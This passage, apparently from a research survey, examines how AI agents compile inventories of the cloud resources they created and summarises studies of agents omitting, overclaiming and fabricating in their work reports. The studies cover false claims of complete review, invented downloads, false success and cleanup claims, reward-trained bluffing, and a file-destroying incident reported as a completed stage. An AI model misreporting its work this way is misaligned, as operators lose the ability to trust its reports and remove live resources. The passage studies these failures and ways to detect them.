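Semenov and Dorofeev propose a system that doesn't use summaries. The agent marks each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context exceeds a limit, an ordinary program deletes material by fixed rules, so no model can introduce errors by rewriting it. The program deletes the oldest actions first, on the grounds that their effects persist in the environment, where the agent can look them up.

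Discarding the records of early actions makes sense for a software project, because an edited file shows the edit. *CompAct-Bench* supports this. At the 75% point, an agent that received neither the history nor a summary still completed 71.9% of software repairs by working from the files it found, but only 7.4% of web research tasks. For an inventory, discarding them is close to the worst choice, because those records show what the agent created. An access key the agent created still exists in the cloud account, but without the record the agent can't tell it from the keys of the operator's colleagues.

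In a test with GPT-5.4, an agent worked through 89 separate tasks in a single session under these rules, with a limit of 80,000 tokens. It succeeded at 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when every task had a fresh session. This is a good result for the method, but it also shows that task success is weak evidence of an accurate inventory, because the agent did about as well while the program was deleting records of what it had done.

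### A ledger written along the way

One remedy is to have the agent record each resource at creation in a file that compaction doesn't touch. Each line would give the resource's type, the provider's identifier for it, the account, the region and the time. In the worked example, a line written on the first day would put the access key back on the list.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared a ledger of this kind with other ways of tracking progress. Their agents managed a simulated purchasing project. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. In one condition, the agent had only the conversation. In another, it also saw an accurate checklist at every turn. In a third, it kept its own ledger of which steps were done or cancelled, and the system showed the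 ledger back to it without checking the entries.

When the models did not reason before each turn, the agent's own ledger worked better than the accurate checklist, even though only the ledger could contain mistakes. The agents often failed to act on the checklist. In one episode, the agent noted that a step was already marked as done on the checklist and then ordered the step again. The ledger probably worked better because writing an entry makes the agent work out the state of a step for itself, while it can easily ignore a list that someone else supplies.

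On PM-Bench, a separate test, the result was reversed, and agents did better with the record that the system showed them. To succeed on this test, an agent must recognise from ordinary text when it is time to take a particular action. An agent can't add something it has overlooked to its own ledger, but a record kept by the system doesn't depend on the agent's attention, which probably explains much of the reversal.

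Both results concern whether agents took the right actions. Agents didn't act on the checklist, but an agent writing an inventory only has to copy out the record. The record therefore needs to be complete, which favours one kept by the system. The purchasing experiment also shows the benefit of software that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Qwen3-235B, an open model, completed 38% of projects without error with the conversation alone and 55% with the checklist. This rose to 98% when a program refused any order that conflicted with the state of the project. A program could likewise refuse to pass on a creation request until the ledger had an entry for it.

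Without such a program, a ledger depends on the agent recording each resource itself. The agent may skip entries while handling an error, or create resources through a script and record only the script. If the instruction to keep a ledger came in an ordinary message, compaction may remove that too, so it is safer to put the instruction in the agent's permanent instructions.

A ledger also can't list resources that never appeared in what the agent saw, but recording each request before sending it helps with some of them. If the agent first writes "requesting a database" and adds the identifier afterwards, a timeout leaves an unfinished entry. In the worked example, that entry would have given the agent a reason to look for the second database. The operator should also copy the ledger elsewhere before deleting the machine it is on. The copy still isn't an independent record, because the agent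 wrote the ledger.

### Searching the full history

Many agents save their complete history to disk even though the model no longer reads it. If the agent or the operator can search that history, they can still find the record of the access key after compaction.

Cost is the main reason agents don't reread their full history at every step. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning an 800,000-token history into a new 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. That is far too much for every user question, but an operator needs an inventory only once before a reset. The inventory is also much shorter than such a summary. At the same prices, reading the history would cost $8 and writing a 2,000-token list would cost 10 cents. If the history were longer than the context window, the model would have to read it in parts.

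Searching the history takes less work than reading all of it, but a search finds only what someone thinks to look for. An agent that doesn't remember creating an access key has no reason to search for "access key". Searching for every command that can create a resource works better, but it still misses resources that a script or template created, unless the agent also opens those files. *Slipstream* says that retrieval from stored histories can be unreliable when many fragments look alike, and an agent's history may contain hundreds of nearly identical commands.

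A model can also miss items when it has the full history in its context, which is a separate cause of bad inventories. One web research task in *CompAct-Bench* had a history of about 700,000 characters. The article the agent was looking for had appeared in an early search result, but the agent never opened it. All twelve models received this history, and only GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the article in its summary. The models were writing general summaries, so a specific request for every created resource might work better.

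A complete history is also a security risk, because anyone who can search it can find the access key's secret string and use the key. Software can remove secrets before saving the history, provided it keeps the identifiers.

### Notes linked to their evidence

A note such as "created an access key for the upload test" is hard to check once the history behind it is gone. A better note links to the provider's reply or quotes the line that contains the identifier. The agent or the operator can then check the note against the original reply.

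Two of these studies used the same principle for other purposes. In the purchasing experiment, the program tracking the project marked a step as done only when it had a valid receipt, even if an agent said it had finished. In *CompAct-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had to quote the source for every error it reported, and a program rejected its answer if a quote did not appear in that source. An operator could check an inventory the same way by rejecting any entry whose identifier doesn't appear in a stored reply from the provider.

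Neither study measured how this would affect an inventory, but links to evidence should raise precision, because they expose resources that the agent invented and details that a summary distorted. They do little for recall, because a resource that no note mentions has no link to follow. Evidence can also become outdated. The reply from the first day proves that the provider issued the access key, but the key may have stopped working since then.

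## What the final summary leaves out and makes up

In the worked example, unseen side effects and compaction leave six of the agent's twelve resources in its context. The agent's inventory lists five of these, omits the sixth, and adds a monitoring dashboard that the agent never built. The omitted resource is a firewall rule, created late in the work when the agent opened a port so that the scheduled job could reach the database. The provider's reply was still in the context when the operator asked for the inventory. The agent had the information it needed to avoid both errors, so they arose while it was writing the list.

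### How a model writes a report

A language model writes a report one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the context and what it has written so far, and the software picks one. A model can copy an identifier exactly from an earlier reply this way. But unlike a database query, the process has no step that finds every creation request in the history and lists each one. The list stops when an ending becomes a likely continuation, even if some resources are missing.

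The model learned what a summary is likely to include from text that people wrote, and people usually name the main parts of finished work and skip the rest. A typical summary of a small data service would mention its storage, database and scheduled job, but not an open port.

A report that contains only true statements but leaves something out, as with the firewall rule, has an error of selection. An agent overclaims when it reports work, or a degree of completeness, that its own history contradicts, such as writing "I checked every region" after checking one. Confabulation is producing a plausible false account without intent to deceive, which is probably how the dashboard got onto the list. A false statement can be both, because overclaiming describes a mismatch with the history and confabulation also describes a cause. Studies of agents' reports can usually establish the mismatch but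 not the cause.

An agent's false claim that its list is complete gives the operator a reason to stop looking for missing resources, even though the claim doesn't change the list's recall or precision.

### How much of the work reports mention

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of what the agents had done. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A model split each closing message into separate claims. Simple rules then matched claims to logged actions by file name or command, and a model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. If A is the set of logged actions and R is the set of claims in the report, then

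omission = 1 − |{a ∈ A : a claim in R matches a}| / |A|

Mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

No useful summary mentions every action, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report that did would be as long as the log. Their measure also lets each claim match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a session with those numbers could score at most 4/59, or 7%, however well the agent chose what to mention. Many actions, such as reading a file, create no resources. If only 4 of the 59 actions created resources and the report named exactly those four, it would omit 93% of the actions and still be a complete inventory. The one-in-eleven figure shows how brief closing messages are, but it is weak evidence about which resources they leave out.

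In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a reader can learn from agents' reports. They had agents work on 37 faults in open-source software, paused each agent at four points, and generated questions about the state of its work. A model scored 92.7% on the 4,799 questions when it read the agent's full history, and 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports.

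One question was which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. The report mentioned a test that used a fake database program, but it didn't identify the two scripts involved. The model with the full history answered correctly in all three attempts, and the model with the reports failed in all three. Two human annotators examined a sample of such failures. One estimated that 55% of the gap came from facts the reports mentioned without enough detail and 42% from facts they omitted. The other's estimates were 59% and 34%. An inventory can fail in the same way, for example by listing "adjusted network settings" instead of the firewall rule's identifier.

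Xu and colleagues warn that the questions may favour exact details such as identifiers, because a model wrote them. This bias would matter less for an inventory, because an operator needs those details to remove a resource.

### Drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also extracted the plans that agents stated as they worked. On average, agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. To find out whether reports followed the plan or the log, the researchers reduced all three to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Let P be the plan, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order. Their index is

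repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, A) / |R|

A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

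Part of this correlation follows from the definition. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. But the definition doesn't make the index positive whenever the agent departs from the plan, so the positive values in the sessions with large departures are a real finding.

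The dashboard in the worked example fits this pattern. On the first day the agent wrote a task list that ended with "monitoring dashboard", and the software around the model puts that list back into the context after every compaction. The agent spent its remaining time on the scheduled job's permission error and never started the dashboard. When the operator asks for an inventory, "monitoring dashboard" is in the context next to the names of resources that do exist. The only sign that the dashboard doesn't exist is the lack of a reply from the provider, which a model can easily overlook. Without the false entry, the list's precision would have been 100% instead of 83%.

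This explanation is plausible, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's correlation doesn't show that it's right. They compared types of action, so building a dashboard and editing a script might both count as writing. Their examples are more relevant. One agent reported that it had created pull request 117, a proposal to merge its code, but the log contains no command that creates a pull request. Another reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them.

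The study has no reliable rate for such false claims because its method for counting them failed a check. A model judged whether the log supported each claim, but when the researchers judged 99 of the claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56% (κ = 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model found support for 67% of these claims, and the human coder for 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The hand-coded figure isn't a general rate either, because the researchers selected the 99 claims to represent each of the model's verdicts.

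False entries can also come from expectations instead of a plan. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a model reviewing a mathematical proof approved it despite a faulty step. Its report restated that step in its correct form and claimed that every step had a justification, though the faulty one had none. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given. An agent might likewise list a dashboard it never created because most data services have one.

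### Claims of complete work

The same study's main experiment, OverclaimBench, measures whether agents admit that they skipped part of a task. Twelve models reviewed collections of files, such as the source code of a payments service or a software team's backlog, and wrote a one-page brief on each. The prompt asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. A model then compared the agent's claims with the list of unread files.

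Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Context window size doesn't explain this. The largest collection filled 76% of the smallest window among the eight proprietary models, and no other collection filled more than 27%. Compaction doesn't explain the unread files either, because the researchers searched the whole transcript for anything the agent had seen. An agent might conceivably lose track of which files it had skipped, but this is hard to believe for the smallest collection, which filled only 3.5% of the smallest window.

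The researchers made the reviews demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't describe agents' work in general. They do show that an agent may claim to have covered everything when its own history contains evidence that it didn't.

In a further experiment, six of the models repeated the reviews, in 600 runs with subagents and 600 without. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But agents that used subagents were less likely to admit the gaps in an incomplete review, and 93.8% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7% without subagents.

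One possible reason for false claims in the final summary is that a parent agent may repeat a subagent's claim to have read all its files, with no way to tell that it is false. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, each from a different session. One researcher compared every report with the earlier records of its session, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

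A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. Some of these claims may have been true by luck, so fewer than 37% of the reports may contain an actual falsehood. But the researchers left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, and some of those were probably unfaithful too. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the 37% figure is not an estimate for coding agents in general.

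To find out what kinds of errors occur, Yang and colleagues separately collected cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Case from a coding report | Possible counterpart in an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
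| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed its work to the wrong repository | "All test resources deleted", when one still exists |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Fourteen unfinished tasks, when there were ten | Three machines, when there are two |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A tool prints no closing message in test mode, when it does | Deleting a machine also deletes its disk, when it doesn't |
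| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version is "healthy", when the health check was for the old one | A database is idle, when the idle one is its duplicate |

The case closest to an inventory is the miscounted tasks. An agent kept each task in its own file. It started with six files, created four more, and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. All four new files existed, so the agent had described its own actions correctly and got only the total wrong. When the user asked about the jump, the agent listed the directory, found ten files, and corrected both its answer and the project's status file.

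In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. The share was 26.66% in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. These percentages cover only contested episodes, so they don't show what proportion of all agent reports are wrong.

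Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes fell, and the growth was not statistically significant within either command-line or editor sessions alone. The larger share is therefore weak evidence that agents misreport their work more often than they used to.

Developers can only object to errors they notice. They tend to notice a feature that doesn't work, but a forgotten access key causes no visible fault, so complaints probably understate omissions. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes, of all kinds, that had a visible resolution.

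These results are not fully independent because several of the studies share data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and it supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Yang and colleagues found the admitted errors they studied by starting from Tang and colleagues' annotations. OverclaimBench and the experiments by Xu and colleagues provide separate evidence.

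### Whether training rewards explain it

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers a similar explanation. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that a grader scores highly. If the grader relies on the agent's report, a false claim of success can score as high as finished work, while admitting a gap may score lower. A false claim also saves the agent more work when the task is more tedious.

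Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this mechanism on small models. In one task, a model had to judge whether a program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it earned a reward r only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. If it answered "correct", it always earned a reward b, because tests can't prove a program correct. On a buggy program, the false answer earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if

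p × r > b

If the model succeeds 70% of the time and the reward for success, r, is 1, honest attempts earn 0.7 on average. The model should therefore learn to bluff if the false answer earns 0.8, but not if it earns 0.5. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, and no model ended up bluffing when honest attempts earned more on average. In six of the seven combinations, models learned to bluff when honest attempts earned sufficiently less.

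In one setting, the researchers could read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, so its false answers weren't due to missing information. Rewarding the honest answer too much also caused errors. When honest attempts received three times as much reward as bluffs on average, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different stages of its training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the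 time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As o3's training progressed, its honesty thus came to depend more on what it believed would earn a reward.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect when it rewarded small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one model, the number of fabricated claims more than doubled. But false claims are more obviously useful for persuasion than for an agent's report on its own work.

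These experiments show that rewards can produce false statements, but they don't show that rewards caused the false reports in OverclaimBench or SWE-chat. OverclaimBench didn't test the cause, but it cites OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

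Perhaps that remedy didn't carry over from impossible tasks to tedious ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so training never distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. There is good evidence that rewards for apparent success partly explain why agents overclaim. Such rewards are less necessary to explain why agents leave things out, since people also do that when they summarize.

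### What carries over to an inventory

Readers of a closing message usually want a short account of the result, so an agent may be right to leave out a firewall rule. The rule does belong in an inventory if an operator has asked for every resource. Omissions from closing messages are therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would omit from an inventory.

Asking directly helps a great deal. When Xu and colleagues put their questions to copies of the agents, without letting them use tools, the copies scored 93.6%. They could state most of what the agents' reports had left out. But each question named its subject, whereas an agent asked for an inventory has to think of firewall rules unprompted. The 93.6% is therefore closer to how often an agent would correctly answer "Did you change any firewall rules?" than to how much of an inventory it would recall.

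Operators can use this by asking about each type of resource in turn. Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding different kinds of summary to existing reports. An ordinary summary raised the reader's score only from 51.2% to 51.8%. A structured summary raised it to 59.7%, and one that had to cover specified categories of information raised it to 68.6%. The more effective summaries were also longer. When the researchers kept the added length about equal, specifying categories beat an ordinary summary by only about 2.4 percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra text, which an operator can easily allow.

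The OverclaimBench results are less encouraging. Agents were explicitly asked to review a collection and describe the scope of their review, and most of those that didn't review all of it failed to say so. Making an inventory is similar, because the agent has to go through a long history or query every region for every type of resource. An agent could check two regions out of twenty and report that it had checked the whole account. Of all these findings, false claims of complete coverage seem the most likely to carry over to inventories.

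The rate of unfaithful claims in coding reports applies less well to inventories, because most of those claims are about whether software works, while an inventory mostly consists of claims that things exist. But an inventory contains many more statements than a closing message. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being false, a report with four statements has an 8% chance of containing at least one false statement, and an inventory with 50 has a 64% chance.

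None of these studies compared an agent's list of cloud resources with the contents of the account, so none directly measured the list's recall or precision.

### Requiring evidence for each entry

An operator can require the agent to give evidence for every entry in the inventory. Yang and colleagues propose that a coding report should state exactly what each claim is about, the record that supports it, the conditions of any check, and what remains unchecked. An entry for a database would then include when the agent last confirmed that the database was running, as well as the provider's reply. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

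Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that evidence helps the reader. The researchers took facts that reports had mentioned too vaguely and added either another mention or supporting detail from the history. Another mention made no detectable difference, but the detail raised the reader's score by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone. They selected the detail knowing the right answers, so an agent choosing its own evidence would probably do less well.

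Attached evidence can be wrong too. *TRACER* (2026), which tests whether agents can trace their statements to tool results, lists as errors references to tool calls that don't exist and citations that don't depend on the evidence they cite. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing a source that supports the claim. The agent in the worked example could cite its task list as evidence that it built the dashboard. The list is relevant, but it shows only that the agent meant to build one.

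Demanding identifiers can also lead an agent to supply the wrong ones. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested how the wording of tool output affects agents' claims. Clearer wording cut false claims about completeness to zero, but agents still made errors about identifiers in 94% of answers. In those cases, the user asked for a scan's identifier, but the tool output contained only a document's identifier. An operator should let the agent write "identifier unknown", since a wrong identifier could lead someone to delete another team's resource.

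A strict rule against unsupported entries can also lower recall. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims encourages them to leave things out. The rule would also exclude the database whose creation request timed out, since the agent's only evidence of it is an error message. The agent could list such requests separately, as unconfirmed.

Evidence for each entry can't show that the list is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a more general result, that a record written only by the party being audited can't prove that it is complete. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking claims about how agents performed in tests, therefore requires a fixed set of records as well as evidence for each claim, so that missing records can be noticed. For an agent's list of resources, the provider's log of creation requests could serve as that set.

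## Tool results reported wrongly

The agent in the worked example left the firewall rule off its inventory. Suppose the operator then asks about each type of resource in turn. When she reaches firewall rules, the agent recalls the one it created, sends the provider a request to remove it, and reports "Firewall rule removed." The operator crosses the rule off her list, but the rule still exists and the port is still open.

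On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, this can happen without an error message. A removal request can identify a rule by its values, such as the port and the range of addresses it admits. Suppose the agent gives a slightly different range from the one it used when it opened the port. According to AWS, a request that matches no rule in the account's default network returns no error, and the output describes the rules that AWS did not remove. In any other network, the same request returns an error. An agent that checks only for errors would therefore wrongly report that it had removed the rule from the default network.

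### How a wrong outcome changes the inventory

A false failure, the opposite of a false success, is a claim that an action failed when it worked. How either affects an inventory depends on whether the agent was creating or deleting a resource.

| Action | What happened | What the agent reports | Effect on the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Failed | Done | False entry |
| Creation | Worked | Failed | Missing entry |
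| Deletion | Failed | Done | Hides a live resource |
| Deletion | Worked | Failed | False entry |

When an agent wrongly reports that it created a resource, it often discovers the mistake while still working because a later step fails. A script can't write to a database that doesn't exist, for instance. When the agent wrongly reports that a creation failed, it can try again and create a duplicate. A timeout can have the same result, but there the agent never learns the outcome, whereas here it receives the outcome and misreads it, for example by taking a warning printed next to a new machine's identifier for an error.

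A false cleanup claim, meaning a false success about a deletion, does the most harm at a reset. Few later steps depend on a resource being gone, so the agent is unlikely to notice its mistake. It may also do much of its deleting just before the reset, and soon afterwards it loses the credentials it would need to try again. In the worked example, the agent reported the firewall rule as removed, which left the inventory's recall at 5/12 and gave the operator a reason to stop checking the firewall. Reporting the rule as live would have raised recall to 6/12.

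### How agents misread results

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files because Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, didn't notice that a command had failed. As Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* says the moves reportedly overwrote all but one file. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. According to Gupta's analysis in the same database, each file therefore took the same name and replaced the one before it.

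The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty, and declared this stage complete. It expected a successful move to leave the folder empty, but destroying the files had also emptied it. An inventory written then would have listed a folder and files that didn't exist, and left out the surviving file under its new name. This is one user's account of a model that is now old, but the same could happen whenever an agent doesn't notice that it failed to create something.

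Sometimes the agent does check for failure but relies on a weak signal, the exit code. This is a number that a command returns when it finishes, and by convention zero means success. A zero shows only that the program ended in a way its programmer counted as success. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so a cleanup script that deletes five resources and then prints "done" returns zero even if the third deletion failed, unless someone wrote the script to stop at the first error. The standard Unix command for deleting files has an option that ignores missing files. With that option, the command returns zero even if the agent mistypes a file's name and the real file still exists.

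Cloud providers also often accept a request before they carry it out. HTTP status code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished it. This code belongs to the same group as the code for ordinary success, so software that treats the whole group alike will report the work as done. An accepted deletion can still fail. For example, a provider may start deleting everything that a template created and stop minutes later because a storage bucket still contains files. *HINTBench* gives a comparable example, in which an agent tells the user that it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

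An agent can also report a status that has gone out of date since the agent read it. The reply "creating" stays in the context after the provider has finished creating the resource, and the model can copy it into a report an hour later. Compaction can make this harder to notice, because a summary may keep the status but drop the time the agent read it.

An agent may even report an outcome without having seen any result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights on a website. It clicked on the page, skipped the snapshot that would have shown what happened, and announced "Perfect!" It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and falsely told the user that the booking was complete. An inventory based on that report would contain a false entry for the booking, and someone would have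 to remove the calendar events.

### How often agents report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani measured false success on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark checks the final state of a database, regardless of what the agent says. Of 9,876 runs with eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failed runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not taken place, such as a refund.

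The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani's higher figure of 75.8%, from the personal-app tasks in AppWorld, covers only a narrower set of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure. These runs used two agent designs that sometimes recorded failure, and models of the GPT-4o generation or older. Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording success or failure.

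In the AppWorld false successes, agents typically read data several times and then declared the task complete without having changed anything. An agent cleaning up an account could similarly list the access keys, find the one it should delete, and report it as deleted without ever sending the delete request. False successes made up a larger share of the failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

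An operator needs a different number, the share of "deleted" entries that are wrong. Let f be the share of deletions that fail and s the share of those failures that the agent reports as done. If the agent reports every successful deletion correctly, then

false share of "deleted" entries = f × s / (1 − f + f × s)

Suppose an agent attempts 400 deletions, 5% of them fail, and it reports 45% of the failures as done, which is roughly the rate on tau2-bench's airline tasks. It will list 389 resources as deleted, and only nine of those entries (2.3%) will be false. An operator who spot-checks a few entries will probably find nothing wrong, even though nine of the 20 resources that still need deleting are listed as deleted.

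### Broken tools and weak error signals

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when their tools don't work. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, most of which needed a tool that was missing or broken, or asked for a file that didn't exist. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

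In another group of tasks, the agent had to download a document and use it, but it had no download tool. Agents failed to report this in 72% of runs. In 22%, they wrote a document themselves and saved it as the download, without indicating that it was invented. Guo and colleagues call such behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the agent report more success than it achieved, whether or not it does so knowingly.

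An inventory check that only tests for existence misses these invented documents. An entry such as "policy report, downloaded" passes because a file with that name is in the right folder. The list's precision can therefore look perfect even though some entries misdescribe what exists.

Some of the misreporting depended on how the user phrased the request. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested. An inventory form that allows only "live" or "deleted" could similarly lead an agent to leave failures unreported, so the operator should add "failed" and "unknown". Telling the three models not to guess and to report problems also cut the share of unreported failures, from 64–83% to 25–50%.

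*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a lower rate, with agents making up a value, or inventing a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the status in the tool's response signalled the failure. Agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly.

This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, since their broken tools did return error messages. The models and tasks differed, but the form of the errors may also explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that an error shown as a line of text in one step is a weak signal, which a model may treat as a minor glitch. If so, much of the problem lies in how tools are built and should be easy to reduce. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports that dishonest answers fell by a factor of about ten when the prompt included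 one more sentence, which named a failure state for the agent to use. When the agent uses that state, it also leaves a marker in the report that a text search can find.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) places the error at a similar point. Its agents accepted faulty data when they first saw it, before retrying anything or drifting from the task. If a cloud provider replies to a failed firewall request with no error and a description of the remaining rules, that is the kind of result such an agent would accept.

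### Events that reports omit or deny

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* tested whether agents report events they did not request. The researchers planted an untrusted file that could run during routine work, then gave agents an ordinary data-processing task in the same workspace. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change. The planted code ran in 62 of 90 runs with 15 models.

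In 49 of those 62 runs, the agent didn't mention the problem in its final report. Ignorance explains only some of these omissions, since the agent had expressed some awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of the 62 runs, and had explicitly identified how the file could run in 28. The user had asked only for help with data, so some agents may have left the problem out as irrelevant, just as closing messages leave out firewall rules.

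Three reports mentioned the file but denied that it had run, so irrelevance can't explain them. The monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those runs. Three denials, with only six runs per model, are too few to support a rate. The study doesn't establish why the agents got this wrong, but another run suggests one way it can happen. In that run, an agent wrote that it should not run the file, and then an ordinary command ran it indirectly. An agent that remembers its decision but misses the side effect would sincerely deny that the file had run. It could make the same mistake about a resource that it decided not to create and then created through a template.

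### Statuses that are out of date

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents know how much of a task they have completed. The researchers used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench and required the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four labels, meaning that it was still gathering information, was ready to act but had changed nothing, had changed something but wasn't finished, or had completed everything. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point and inspecting the resulting state.

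GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in more than 90% of their messages before acting and in 87% to 89% after finishing, but in only 6% to 12% in the middle of a task. Five of the tested models did worst at this stage. When they used a valid but wrong label there, 82% to 90% of the time it was for a state they had already left, so they reported no change when something had changed. In the remaining cases, they reported completion too early.

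If an operator stops an agent in the middle of a job, an error of this kind could make the agent's list omit everything the job has created so far. But a label is less detailed than an inventory, and an agent that chooses the wrong label might still name the right resources if someone asked for them. A model might also use "ready" to mean that it is ready for its next step, and Wang and colleagues caution that the errors don't prove that the model's internal picture of the task is out of date.

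Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, showed a different weakness. They chose the right label 74% to 100% of the time in mid-task, but only 48% to 64% once the task was complete. (Astra's figures ignore formatting that the researchers' program rejected.) Every wrong label at completion named an earlier stage, so these models reported finished work as unfinished. Some may have taken "complete" to mean the customer's problem was solved, which isn't true when the correct ending is to transfer the customer to a person.

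At a reset, that kind of caution is the safer error. The operator loses a few minutes looking for a deleted database that the agent lists as still being deleted, but the company may pay indefinitely for a running database that the agent lists as deleted.

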